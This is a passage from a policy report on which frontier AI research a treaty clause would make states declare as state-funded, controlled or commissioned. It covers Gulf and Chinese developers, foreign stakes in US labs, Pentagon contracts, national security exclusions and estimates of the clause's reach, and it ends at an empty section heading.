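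Humain shows why a state's direct and indirect holdings have to be added together. Aramco, the national oil company, completed its purchase of 49% of Humain in November 2026 and is to invest about $2.6 billion in cash this year, according to *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* (Abdel Azim, 2026). The state and its Public Investment Fund (PIF) own more than 97% of Aramco, so the Saudi state owns about 99% of Humain. If the PIF sold two percentage points of Humain to a private investor, it would lose its majority, but the state would still control Humain through Aramco.

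G42 is the least clear case. It has private shareholders, and no full breakdown of its ownership is public. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and a brother of the president, but he has large business interests of his own. In a monarchy, it can be hard to tell whether a member of the ruling family runs a company for the state or for himself. A sensible rule would be to presume state control when a serving senior official chairs the board, unless the government shows otherwise.

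None of the models in the table led the field when it was released. Training Falcon 180B on 3.5 trillion tokens took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is 18% of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, and less than 1% of its estimate for Grok 4. Some of the newer models also depend on private research. K2 Think and Intern-S1 both start from Qwen models that the Chinese company Alibaba trained and published.

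Training compute is only a rough guide to capability. DeepSeek, a private Chinese developer, used about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model of December 2024, slightly less than the Technology Innovation Institute had used for Falcon 180B. Yet it reported results close to those of the leading US models of the time. Much of the improvement came from more efficient methods, which are the kind of research the AI clause is meant to cover. A state-owned developer with modest computers could make a similar advance, so the fact that it is behind the frontier now isn't a good reason to exempt it.

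### Private developers in China

Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed US ones by about seven months on average since 2023. China's strongest models have come mostly from private companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, so how much China would have to declare depends heavily on whether the state controls these companies.

Public money has become more common in China's AI industry. Central and local governments run guidance funds, which invest in favoured industries and try to attract private investors. According to Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, the state launched national AI funds and committed hundreds of billions of yuan to AI ventures over about eighteen months. JawaPos' *Tiongkok Perkuat Kendali Modal Negara atas DeepSeek dan Startup AI* (2026) reports that the data company PitchBook counted more than 140 AI deals with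 government-linked investors in 2025, compared with fewer than ten a year before 2018. But the count includes these deals however small the government's part in them.

DeepSeek is the best test because the figures are fairly detailed. It had no outside investors until 2026, when it raised money twice:

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Amount raised | About 50 billion yuan | 105.5 billion yuan |
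| State investors' share of the money | 2% | 27% |
| Founder's stake afterwards | 81.65% | 67.4% |

The figures for the state investors' shares come from 凤凰网's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), which summarises a report in The Information. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, put about 20 billion yuan of his own money into the first funding round, according to Jiang's *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (2026). *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites registry filings that list his stakes.

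A 27% share of a funding round is much less than 27% of the company. State investors invested about 28.5 billion yuan in the second round, when DeepSeek was worth an estimated 607.8 billion yuan, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng cements place as world's richest AI model creator*. If they paid the same price as the other investors, they received about 4.7% of the company. The national AI fund's first investment adds about 0.2%, so the state's total stake is roughly 5%, which is too small to let it choose DeepSeek's management.

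Some Chinese authorities also hold special shares, which carry more rights than stakes of their size normally would. In 2021 a company owned by three state bodies bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. Officials use such shares mainly to supervise online content. One director can't outvote the other two but can learn what the board knows, so the state may be able to find out about research it doesn't control.

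Many observers consider shareholdings irrelevant to whether the Chinese state controls a company. On this view, even a founder with two-thirds of the shares can't refuse a serious request from Beijing. The legal scholars Curtis Milhaupt and Wentong Zheng argued in 2015 that large private companies in China resemble state-owned ones in their closeness to officials, their subsidies and the policies they carry out. A 2017 law requires Chinese organisations to assist state intelligence work, and many private companies have Communist Party committees. According to JawaPos, China began in April 2026 to require strategic AI companies to obtain approval before accepting American investment. In DeepSeek's first funding round, the national AI fund was the only outside investor that kept its voting rights.

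There is also good evidence that DeepSeek is a commercial company. It grew out of Liang's hedge fund, and he chose its research aims before the state owned any shares. In the first funding round, all investors except the national fund had to put their money into an entity that Liang holds and promise not to sell for five years. Jiang reports that people had expected a state chip fund to lead that round, but Liang led it himself. He told investors that DeepSeek was interested only in making its models more intelligent. The state may well share that aim, but that doesn't show that the state set it.

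Influence would be a poor test for a declaration, even though the evidence for it is strong, because every government can put pressure on companies in its territory. In June 2026 President Trump asked leading developers to submit their most capable models for government cybersecurity tests before release, according to CNA's *US officials eye government stakes in AI companies, NOTUS reports*. The request was voluntary, but a company that depends on official goodwill might find it hard to refuse. If such pressure made a developer's research state-controlled, the United States would have to declare almost everything its large developers do.

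The two countries differ, because the Chinese state has more ways to apply pressure and meets less resistance from courts. But China would apply the test to its own companies. If the test depended on informal influence, China could say that DeepSeek is independent, and other states would have little to check this against. Votes and appointment rights leave traces in company registers, so other governments could at least ask why China had left out a developer whose directors the state appoints.

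A project that Chinese officials ordered informally would still be state-linked, because the state directed it. China would have to declare the project even if the state owned no shares in the company. Such orders would be hard to detect, and changing the definition of control would not make them easier to detect.

### Minority stakes and the words "carried out anywhere"

The AI clause covers research "carried out anywhere", so it also applies to research that a state controls abroad. MBZUAI, a university founded by Abu Dhabi's government, has opened a laboratory for large models in California. The UAE would have to declare that laboratory's frontier-relevant research. The United States would have to declare it only if it had its own link to the research.

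Foreign governments also own parts of the leading US developers:

- MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company that Sheikh Tahnoon chairs, holds stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). Qatar's state fund has invested in Anthropic and xAI.
- GIC, a Singaporean state fund, owns about 1% of Anthropic after investing more than $4.5 billion, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to drive blockbuster gains for Iconiq, Spark, GIC* (2026).
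- Humain put $3 billion into xAI and now holds shares in SpaceX, which merged with xAI, according to Semafor's *Saudi’s HUMAIN invests $3B in Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). The PIF held SpaceX shares worth $26.4 billion in mid-2026, by the count in CairoScene's *Saudi PIF Discloses $26.38 Billion Stake in SpaceX* (2026).

These large investments buy small ownership stakes. UAE funds have discussed putting up to $10 billion into OpenAI's next round, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI in US$30 billion round talks with UAE funds, BlackRock* (2026). At the proposed valuation of $1.4 trillion, $10 billion would buy about 0.7% of the company.

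Shares don't always carry votes. Amazon is to own about 14.7% of Anthropic after the company's stock market listing, but its class of shares has no votes, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*. Mowshowitz (2026) judges in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders will largely run the company through a special class of share. Singapore's 1% stake doesn't give it control.

A supporter of the broad reading could argue instead that these states have "funded" the research, because an investor who buys new shares gives the company money, and developers spend much of their money on training. If that counted as funding, the UAE, Qatar and Singapore would each have to declare all of Anthropic's frontier-relevant research.

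This would be a bad result, because a fund with 1% of a company cannot demand a description of the company's unpublished research. WTO rules treat a state's purchase of shares as a subsidy only if private investors would not normally have made the same investment. An AI clause could exclude ordinary share purchases on similar grounds but still cover money that a state fund gives for a named research project.

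MGX raises a further problem because the money it invests may come only partly from Abu Dhabi. NDTV's *OpenAI, Anthropic Backer Raises $49 Billion AI Fund* reports that MGX closed a $49 billion fund that includes money from outside investors. If share purchases counted as funding, the UAE would have to trace the source of the money behind each investment.

The US government has also started to buy shares in companies. In 2025 it acquired nearly 10% of the chip maker Intel, about 15% of the mining company MP Materials, and a special share in U.S. Steel that lets it veto some plant closures, according to SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI*. *US government could take a stake in OpenAI* (Thubron, 2026) notes that the Intel stake is passive and came without board seats. In May 2026 the administration announced $2 billion of stakes in nine quantum computing companies.

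The U.S. government had not taken a stake in OpenAI or Anthropic by early October 2026. OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5%, and Trump said "I might" when TIME asked about such investments, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. A passive 5% stake would not make OpenAI's research state-controlled, and if OpenAI gave the shares for free, the stake would not make the research publicly funded either. But if the government held a special share like the one in U.S. Steel, and that share let it block a training run, it would be reasonable to treat the run as controlled. The government could then also insist on knowing what it was being asked to allow.

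Two states will sometimes have to declare the same research. If MBZUAI's laboratory in California won a US government grant for a project, the UAE would declare the project because it controls the laboratory, and the United States would declare it because it funds the project. Declaring it twice does little harm, as with other joint projects.

It would be worse if neither state declared the research. Suppose two governments each own half of a developer that pays for its own research. Neither can choose the management alone, so under the definition above each could say that it doesn't control the research. A drafter should therefore include joint control in the definition and let the two governments agree which of them will declare the research. If they can't agree, both should have to declare it.

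## Carried out on behalf of the state: defence and intelligence work

The last part of the state-link criterion covers research "carried out on behalf of" a state. It matters most in defence and intelligence, where governments rely heavily on companies and universities and keep much of the work secret.

If a ministry pays for research, "funded" already covers it. "On behalf of" adds research that a state asks for without paying. For instance, a company may build a prototype for an army at its own expense, hoping for a later order. Or a defence agency may hold a contest and give money only to the winners, although the losing teams also did research at its request.

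The phrase can't cover all the research behind every product a state buys. When a ministry buys a car, the manufacturer has not designed the engine on the ministry's behalf. A drafter could separate commissioned research from ordinary purchases as follows:

Research is "carried out on behalf of" a state if a state body asked for it in advance and described either the research or a result that the supplier could not deliver without new research.

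Under this definition, it doesn't matter who owns the results. A £180 million British scheme pays companies to develop AI for particular public-sector problems but lets them keep the intellectual property, according to LBC's *British AI firms handed first contracts in £180m government scheme*. The first two contracts are both for commissioned work. Arondite receives £3.1 million for software that lets the Ministry of Defence switch between models from different suppliers, which probably isn't frontier-relevant. Doubleword receives £2 million to help the government run leading models on British computers, and it wants to halve the cost of each unit of output. Whether this work is frontier-relevant is less clear, because some models give better answers when they can compute for longer.

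### Four cases

| Case | Is it on the state's behalf? | What the government would declare |
|---|---|---|
| A defence agency pays a university for new training methods | Yes, and the state also funds it | The project |
| A company adapts its model for a ministry | The adaptation is | The adaptation, if it is frontier-relevant |
| A ministry buys ordinary subscriptions | No | Nothing |
| A laboratory tests a model for a government | The tests are | Usually nothing, because testing does not advance the frontier |

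The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) is the best-known example of the first case. In 2018 it promised more than $2 billion for AI research over several years. One of its programmes, Lifelong Learning Machines, funded research on systems that keep learning after their initial training, and this research could well be frontier-relevant. University researchers with DARPA money usually publish their results, so declaring these projects would reveal little new.

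GenAI.mil, a portal through which US defence staff use commercial chatbots, is mostly an ordinary purchase. By May 2026, 1.3 million people had used it (Valinsky, 2026, *Pentagon strikes deals with 7 Big Tech companies after shunning Anthropic*). In August, xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini on the portal (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The companies may spend the income on research, as they may with income from any customer. If a company tunes a model specially for the portal, that work is commissioned.

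In the fourth case, the government is connected to the model's testing, not its training, as with the tests by the US and UK institutes. The US National Security Agency has run voluntary tests since June 2026 under an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### The US defence contracts of July 2025

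On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office, CDAO (2025), announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each. The government could therefore spend up to $800 million in total, but the actual figure may be much lower. The awards run for two years and are "other transaction agreements", which avoid many of the usual procurement rules, according to Maginative's *Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI just scored the DoD’s Biggest AI Deal Yet*.

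CDAO presented the awards mainly as a way to adopt commercial technology. The Intercept sued for the contract records and obtained more than 400 pages. Its article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that the companies also agreed to build prototypes for uses such as intelligence and logistics. The Pentagon could give the companies test data and briefings on military operations to inform their development work, and the companies would tell the Pentagon about their present and future models. The Pentagon hoped that this would allow "iterative refinement of frontier AI models". At least part of the work is therefore commissioned development and meets the definition above.

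The four companies' relations with the Pentagon then diverged:

- Anthropic refused to let the military use its models on classified networks unless the contract ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated it a "supply chain risk", a label that can bar a company from defence work.
- OpenAI agreed to a contract for classified networks on 27 February. The amended text provides for its engineers to work alongside military staff.
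- Google and xAI also reached follow-up agreements.

In May 2026, eight companies, including Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI's owner SpaceX, had agreements with the Pentagon for classified networks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026). The Pentagon did not disclose the sums, and some of the companies did not yet have formal contracts. Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reports that, according to an official, about 90% of the classified work had moved from Anthropic to other suppliers by September.

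There is less evidence on intelligence agencies. In his newsletter, the researcher Jack Poulson reports that OpenAI has a $3.5 million contract with US Cyber Command and that Anthropic has worked with the CIA and an Australian intelligence agency since at least late 2023. If Australia commissioned frontier-relevant research from Anthropic, Australia would have to declare it, even if the work took place in the United States.

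Some military adaptations would also fall outside the clause because they are not frontier-relevant. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the Pentagon asked for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that it rejected this wording and that the final contract does not contain it. A government lawyer told The Intercept that the document containing the wording was the final version, but later withdrew the statement. Even if OpenAI had built the model, the project might not be frontier-relevant, because a model that refuses less often isn't necessarily more capable. Other states might want to know about such a model, but they would need a different clause to require its declaration.

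### The adapted model or the base model

When a company adapts a model for a ministry, most of the model's ability comes from its original training. Does the contract make that training declarable too?

A defence contract can't turn earlier training into work carried out on behalf of the state. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, five days before the Pentagon announced that it had awarded the company a contract worth up to $200 million. That ceiling is large even compared with the cost of a frontier training run, as Epoch AI has estimated that Grok 4 cost about half a billion dollars to train. But the Pentagon had neither paid for that training under the contract nor asked for it.

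It is less clear how much of a later model's development a government would declare. Suppose a ministry tells a company that its model is poor at reading satellite images, and the company adds more of them to the training data for its next general model. On the narrow reading, the government declares only the work on images, while on the broad reading it declares the development of the whole model, because part of it was for the ministry.

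The narrow reading of "on behalf of the state" seems better. Banks and hospitals also tell developers what they want, and a developer that listens to them is still working for itself. The base model's training should count only if the contract calls for it, pays for part of it or lets the ministry set requirements for it.

An entry that covers only the adaptation of an existing model leaves out nearly all the computation. For example, a company that adapted the Swiss model Apertus with a billion tokens would use about one fifteen-thousandth of the compute of the original training, which took 15 trillion tokens. The entry could therefore make a powerful military model look like a minor project, so it should also name the base model and its developer.

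The litigation over Anthropic's designation shows how closely the two models remain connected. A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under one law in September 2026, after a court in California ruled against the Pentagon under another in August, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request in November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

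The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate ClaudeGov, the company's model for government use, after deployment. But Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the court found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory update it. This is evidence that the developer can influence the government's version, but the base training would be state-linked only if the government influenced that training.

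### Chinese procurement and government-led projects

China's military also buys AI from outside suppliers. *Harnessed Lightning*, a 2021 study by Ryan Fedasiuk and colleagues at Georgetown University, found 343 AI contracts among the procurement records that Chinese military units and state-owned defence companies published in part of 2020. It estimated that the military spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. A later Georgetown study found about 2,900 notices of AI contract awards from 2023 and 2024. Nearly three-quarters of the suppliers with at least two awards reported no state ownership.

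The words "on behalf of" therefore matter in China as well, because most of these suppliers would not meet the test of control. But many of the contracts are for finished equipment or software that applies existing methods. Reuters reported in 2025 that about a dozen Chinese military tenders from that year mentioned DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek publishes its models, so the military can use them without commissioning anything from the company. Public notices also leave out secret purchases, which may include the most advanced research.

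A government could go further and hire companies to build a frontier model for the state. In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The Genesis Mission is large but mostly applies AI to science, and the British scheme consists of much smaller contracts. If a state set up a programme like the one the commission recommended, companies would clearly be training the base model on the state's behalf, and the state would have a strong motive to keep the programme secret.

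### The national security exclusion

Under the Model Protocol, a state without nuclear weapons has no general right to leave military research out of its declaration. It can ask for "managed access", which might mean covering sensitive equipment before inspectors arrive, but it must still report the project.

Article 1.b of the US protocol does contain such a right. The United States may refuse to apply the protocol where it decides that doing so would give the IAEA access to "activities of direct national security significance", or to related places or information. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Information and Overview of the Additional Protocol Regulations (APR)* (2008) calls this the national security exclusion. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the five states it recognises as having nuclear weapons to accept any safeguards. The Department of Commerce explains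 that the United States volunteered, partly to show other countries that the protocol would not put them at a commercial disadvantage.

Several agencies collect information for the US declaration:

- The Department of Commerce collects it from private companies and most other organisations.
- The Nuclear Regulatory Commission does so for the sites it regulates.
- The Departments of Energy and Defense have their own rules for their own locations.
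- The CIA and the State Department are also outside the Commerce rules. Commerce does not mention any separate regulations for them, so they presumably give their information directly to the officials who compile the declaration.

The government combines this information, removes whatever it has decided to exclude and sends the rest to the IAEA. Some research is left out before this step because the Commerce rules cover only "civil" research, although Article 2.a.(i) does not contain that word.

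An AI treaty with the same exclusion would nominally cover defence research but let governments leave it out of their declarations. Suppose the Pentagon spends $500 million on a secret project to train a frontier model and gives a university $200,000 for small experiments. Both projects are state-linked, but under the exclusion the United States might declare only the university's.

The exclusion does less damage in the nuclear case, because the IAEA is mainly concerned with whether states without nuclear weapons are secretly developing them, and the United States is already known to have them. With AI, other states may be worried about the secret military projects themselves.

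The exclusion could also extend to civilian research. Leading US developers now supply models for classified networks, and a government could argue that details of how they train those models are "associated" with military activities. An international body would struggle to challenge that claim without seeing the details.

It is also unclear which states should have the right to exclude defence and intelligence research from their declarations. The Non-Proliferation Treaty divides states into those with nuclear weapons and those without, but AI has no comparable legal division. If only the leading AI powers could exclude research, other states would resent it. If every party could, the clause would cover little beyond civilian work. A treaty with no exclusion would be fairer, but the states with the most to declare might not join. Governments often insist on such exceptions. The EU AI Act,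 for example, exempts systems that are exclusively for military use.

### What happened with biological defence

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but allows research on defence against them. It has no inspectors, but its parties have agreed to exchange information every year as "confidence-building measures", and since 1991 this has included their national biological defence programmes. The form asks for each programme's aims, main research areas and funding, the share spent on contractors, and details of the laboratories involved. The exchange is a political commitment, and many states send nothing.

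The United States did take part. In the 1990s it described its main military programme, including the Army's research institute at Fort Detrick in Maryland. But on 4 September 2001 the New York Times revealed three projects that the United States had not reported:

- In Clear Vision, the CIA built and tested a model of a small Soviet bomb for spreading germs. It did not use dangerous germs.
- In BACHUS, a Pentagon agency assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from equipment on open sale. The aim was to learn whether terrorists could do the same, and what signs would give them away. The factory made harmless bacteria.
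- In Jefferson, the Defense Intelligence Agency planned to produce a strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had described, to find out whether the US vaccine worked against it.

US officials replied that the projects were defensive and therefore legal, and that secrecy kept adversaries from learning about American weaknesses. The legal argument is reasonable for BACHUS and Jefferson, because the convention allows work with germs for protective purposes. Clear Vision's legality was more doubtful, because the convention separately bans devices for delivering germs in war, and that ban has no explicit exception for protective purposes.

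Whether or not the projects were legal, the US reports were incomplete. They covered a large and fairly open programme but left out smaller work by intelligence agencies and their contractors, so other governments did not learn of that work from the exchange. Secrecy also made the projects look worse, because outsiders cannot easily tell whether a hidden germ factory is meant for defence or attack.

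A binding duty to declare would have made the omissions harder to justify. In 2000 governments were negotiating such a duty as a protocol to the convention, and the BWC Ad Hoc Group's *Procedural Report of the Ad Hoc Group of the States Parties* (2000) contains the draft. The United States rejected the later text in July 2001. According to the New York Times, officials said the need to keep projects like these secret was an important reason.

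### What a state could declare about secret research

The draft is a useful model, though governments had not agreed on most of these passages. Under one version, states would describe the general objectives, main elements and funding arrangements of their biological defence programmes and summarise the research. They would also declare every facility where scientists and technicians spent at least five person-years on the work annually. States would keep a right to protect national security information.

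A compromise text followed in March 2001. It left out trivial cases, such as one person keeping up with the scientific literature (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001, *The Composite Protocol Text*).

A staff threshold would be less reliable for AI, because four researchers might find a much cheaper way to train models. A drafter could require states to declare any project that passes either a staff or a compute threshold, but some important work would still fall below both.

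An entry for a secret AI programme in the IAEA's imaginary state might read:

> Ruritania's Ministry of Defence has a programme on training methods for general-purpose models. It involved 50–100 person-years this year and used between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP. Contractors did about half of the work. The programme started from a commercial model, which Ruritania has named in a confidential annex. Ruritania has withheld two other projects.

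This reveals no method, result or military use. Ranges hide small changes from year to year, but a jump from one range to the next would still be visible. The international body could compare the declared compute with what it knows about Ruritania's chip purchases and ask questions if they did not match.

US practice suggests that such an entry is feasible. When CDAO announced the July 2025 awards, it named the companies and gave the maximum value of the awards and the general purpose of the work. But the contracts became public only after The Intercept sued for them, and the government redacted the descriptions of later work. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, basic facts about the Pentagon's AI systems are often hidden even from Congress.

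The main objection is that a rival learns something even from a short entry. A sudden rise in staff numbers could show that a programme was going well. Caroline Zier, who leads OpenAI's work on national security strategy, has urged US negotiators to consider what information they can expect from China in return for their own, according to Broadband Breakfast. States could reduce this risk by submitting their entries on the same day, though an honest state would still reveal more than one that lied.

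The draft protocol also gives states 180 days to report anything about past programmes that they later discover they should have declared. For AI, a similar rule would give defence ministries time to correct honest mistakes, such as omitting a contractor's project that the responsible office had not heard about.

The last sentence of Ruritania's entry may be the most important. Under the US exclusion, a government can lawfully leave out a project without telling the IAEA that anything is missing. If an AI treaty required each state to report how many projects it had withheld, a state could hide a project completely only by reporting a false number, which would breach the treaty.

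## How much frontier AI research the criterion would reach

A declaration would probably cover only a few percent of the world's frontier AI research if the state link is read narrowly, and might cover about a fifth if it is read broadly. It would cover well over half if a single government contract brought in everything a company does. These are rough estimates, because nobody publishes a list of frontier research with its sponsors.

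The reach of the criterion is the share of frontier activity that is state-linked:

> reach = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Each developer has a weight *w* for the size of its role at the frontier, and a fraction *s* of its work is state-linked. The criterion's reach is the average of *s*, weighted by *w*. Suppose a national laboratory has a weight of 1 and all its work is state-linked, while a private company has a weight of 9 and a ministry commissions 10% of its work. The reach is then (1 × 1 + 9 × 0.1) ÷ 10, or 19%.

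### Four possible weights

The choice of weight matters because frontier activity has no natural unit. Four are available, and the third row of the table divides the second into all notable models and the record-setters only:

| Weight | Narrow reading | Broad reading | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI computing capacity, by owner | 2–15% | About 20% or less | Who uses the machines, and for what |
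| Notable models of 2025 | 3% or less | 8% or less, before defence contracts | Research that does not lead to a notable model |
| Record-setting models | About 0% | Anything up to 100%, depending on defence contracts | Every developer just behind the leader |
| Research money (US only) | 5% or less | Higher, but nobody has the data | Secret budgets, and how well the money is spent |
| Research work inside companies | Probably about 0% | Unknown | Work that companies do not report |

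#### Computing capacity

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) has the best data on ownership, drawn from public information on about 500 systems. Governments' and universities' share of computing performance fell from about 60% in 2019 to 15% in early 2025, while companies' share rose from under 40% to about 80%. The remaining 5% or so is in a mixed category, which includes private projects that received more than a quarter of their funding from a government. A company's system with 20% public funding therefore counts as private, although a rule that included any share of public funding would cover it.

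The 15% public share is probably too high. Pilz and colleagues estimate that they found only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and governments are usually more open about their machines than companies are. If the dataset included every public machine, the true public share would be 1.5–3%.

The public share has probably also fallen since March 2025. According to Epoch AI, public capacity has grown by a factor of 1.8 a year and private capacity by a factor of 2.7. If both rates continued, a public share of 15% in March 2025 would have shrunk to about 8% by December 2026.

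Ownership of computing is a poor guide to who does the research. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing, while Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Companies also often own chips that governments help to pay for. Nvidia made about 15% of its AI sales in 2025 to "sovereign AI" projects, its term for those that governments outside the United States support, but Epoch AI notes that companies appear to own most of these projects. On the broad reading, some of that capacity would be state-linked even though its owners are private.

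Much of the world's AI computing is also used for things other than frontier AI. The five developers with the most computing probably used less than half of the world total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The rest is used for tasks such as choosing which advertisements people see. Public machines likewise spend much of their time on ordinary science.

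#### Leading models

The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, uses Epoch AI's list of notable models. Companies produced 87 of the 95 models from 2025, companies and universities together produced five, a university alone produced one, and other organisations produced two.

If the last three were all state-linked, the criterion would reach 3% of the listed models. Adding the five collaborations would raise that to 8%, and adding the four models from LG, which has South Korean public support, would raise it to about 13%. These figures give a small specialist model the same weight as a company's flagship. They are also based on who built each model, so they do not show whether a defence ministry commissioned any of the work.

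A stricter weight would count only the models that set a new record on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. According to Epoch AI, every record-setter since 2023 has been American, and those it names come from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. GPT-4 held the lead for about a year, and Epoch AI found that no later model had led for even a third as long. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174.

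There is no public evidence that a government commissioned the main training of any record-setting model, so under the narrow reading the criterion would reach almost no frontier research. But counting only record-setting models leaves out developers who are slightly behind. Chinese models have trailed American ones by as little as four months, and research that produces a model four months behind the record is still relevant to the frontier.

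#### Money

The United States spent about $20.4 billion on public AI contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024, an average of $1.7 billion a year, according to Stanford HAI. Private investment in American AI was $285.9 billion in 2025. European governments awarded about $3.7 billion in AI contracts between 2013 and 2024, including $1.6 billion from the United Kingdom.

Public spending has grown since. The agencies in the US Genesis Mission alone had committed more than $5 billion by July 2026. But Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned about 145 times as much capital spending for 2026, or about $725 billion according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026).

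The comparison exaggerates the difference because the capital spending pays for buildings and chips that the four companies also use for advertising and for running customers' websites. They rent some of these machines to OpenAI and Anthropic, so adding those two companies' computing bills to the $725 billion would count the same machines twice.

OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026. In 2025, about half of its computing went to research and development (R&D), including training, and the other half to serving users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If that division still holds, OpenAI alone will spend about $25 billion on computing for R&D in 2026, more than the US government's AI contracts and grants over twelve years.

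If the other four large American developers spend in proportion to the computing they had at the end of 2025, the five together are spending about $88 billion. Public money of $1.7–5 billion would then be 2–5% of the total. The true share is lower because most public AI projects apply AI to something else rather than advancing it.

#### Research work inside companies

Frontier AI research could be measured most directly in hours of work or completed experiments. Companies do not publish these figures in a form that can be added up, and a unit of research is becoming harder to define because AI systems now do part of the work.

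Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude, under human supervision, "leads" 26% of the company's AI R&D, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. It had also reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May.

OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. Among tasks of four to eight hours that the system completed successfully, more than half needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

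All these figures are self-reported, and the two companies measure different things. Some outside evidence supports the general trend. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, an independent group that evaluates AI, tested public models. They concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research were improving quickly and becoming harder to measure.

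Neither company's figures include a state-linked fraction. That fraction is probably close to zero on the narrow reading, because the companies direct and fund this research themselves.

### What one defence contract can change

The five American developers with the most computing show how much depends on the reading. Epoch AI estimates their computing in H100-equivalents, meaning the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same capacity. The table uses these estimates as weights and applies three rules:

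- **Narrow reading:** only the work that the Pentagon commissions counts.
- **Broad reading:** the development of the general model that the Pentagon helped to shape counts too.
- **Whole-developer rule:** one contract makes all of a company's research state-linked.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | Narrow | Broad | Whole-developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1% | 25% | 100% |
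| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1% | 25% | 100% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 1% | 25% | 100% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 1% | 25% | 100% |
| **Reach** | | **0.8%** | **21%** | **84%** |

The Pentagon awards of July 2025, which went to all these developers except Meta, are worth at most $100 million a year each. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on computing in 2025, about half of it on R&D, so its award could have paid for roughly 1% of its R&D computing. The percentage may be higher for Anthropic, which spent a little over 40% as much as OpenAI on computing. But even if it were 3% for all four recipients, the overall share would be only 2.5%.

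The 25% in the broad column is an assumption. It should be well below 100%, because a developer works on many things besides its next general model. According to Epoch AI, most of OpenAI's R&D computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than the final training of models. A figure of 10% would give a reach of 8%, and 50% would give 42%.

The weights include computing used to serve users, which isn't research. This would affect the result only if some of the five devoted a much larger share of their computing to research than others did.

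The whole-developer rule goes further than the broad reading, but a negotiator who wanted wide coverage might well propose it. It would need only a short change in wording, such as referring to research by "any organisation that receives state funding" instead of research that the state funds. That change would raise American coverage from less than 1% to 84%, or to 100% if Meta also had a contract.

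Better computing estimates would help much less than a clear definition, because errors in the current estimates change the result relatively little. The whole-developer rule would give 69% if Meta's figure were at the top of Epoch's range and the others at the bottom, and 92% if Meta's were at the bottom and the others at the top.

Under the rule, coverage would also depend on events unrelated to research. If Anthropic lost its last government contract after its dispute with the Pentagon, coverage would fall from 84% to 64%, even though the company's researchers would be doing the same work. A developer could also turn down a small contract to keep its research out of the declaration, which would reduce governments' access to good models without giving other states any more information.

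### Coverage by country

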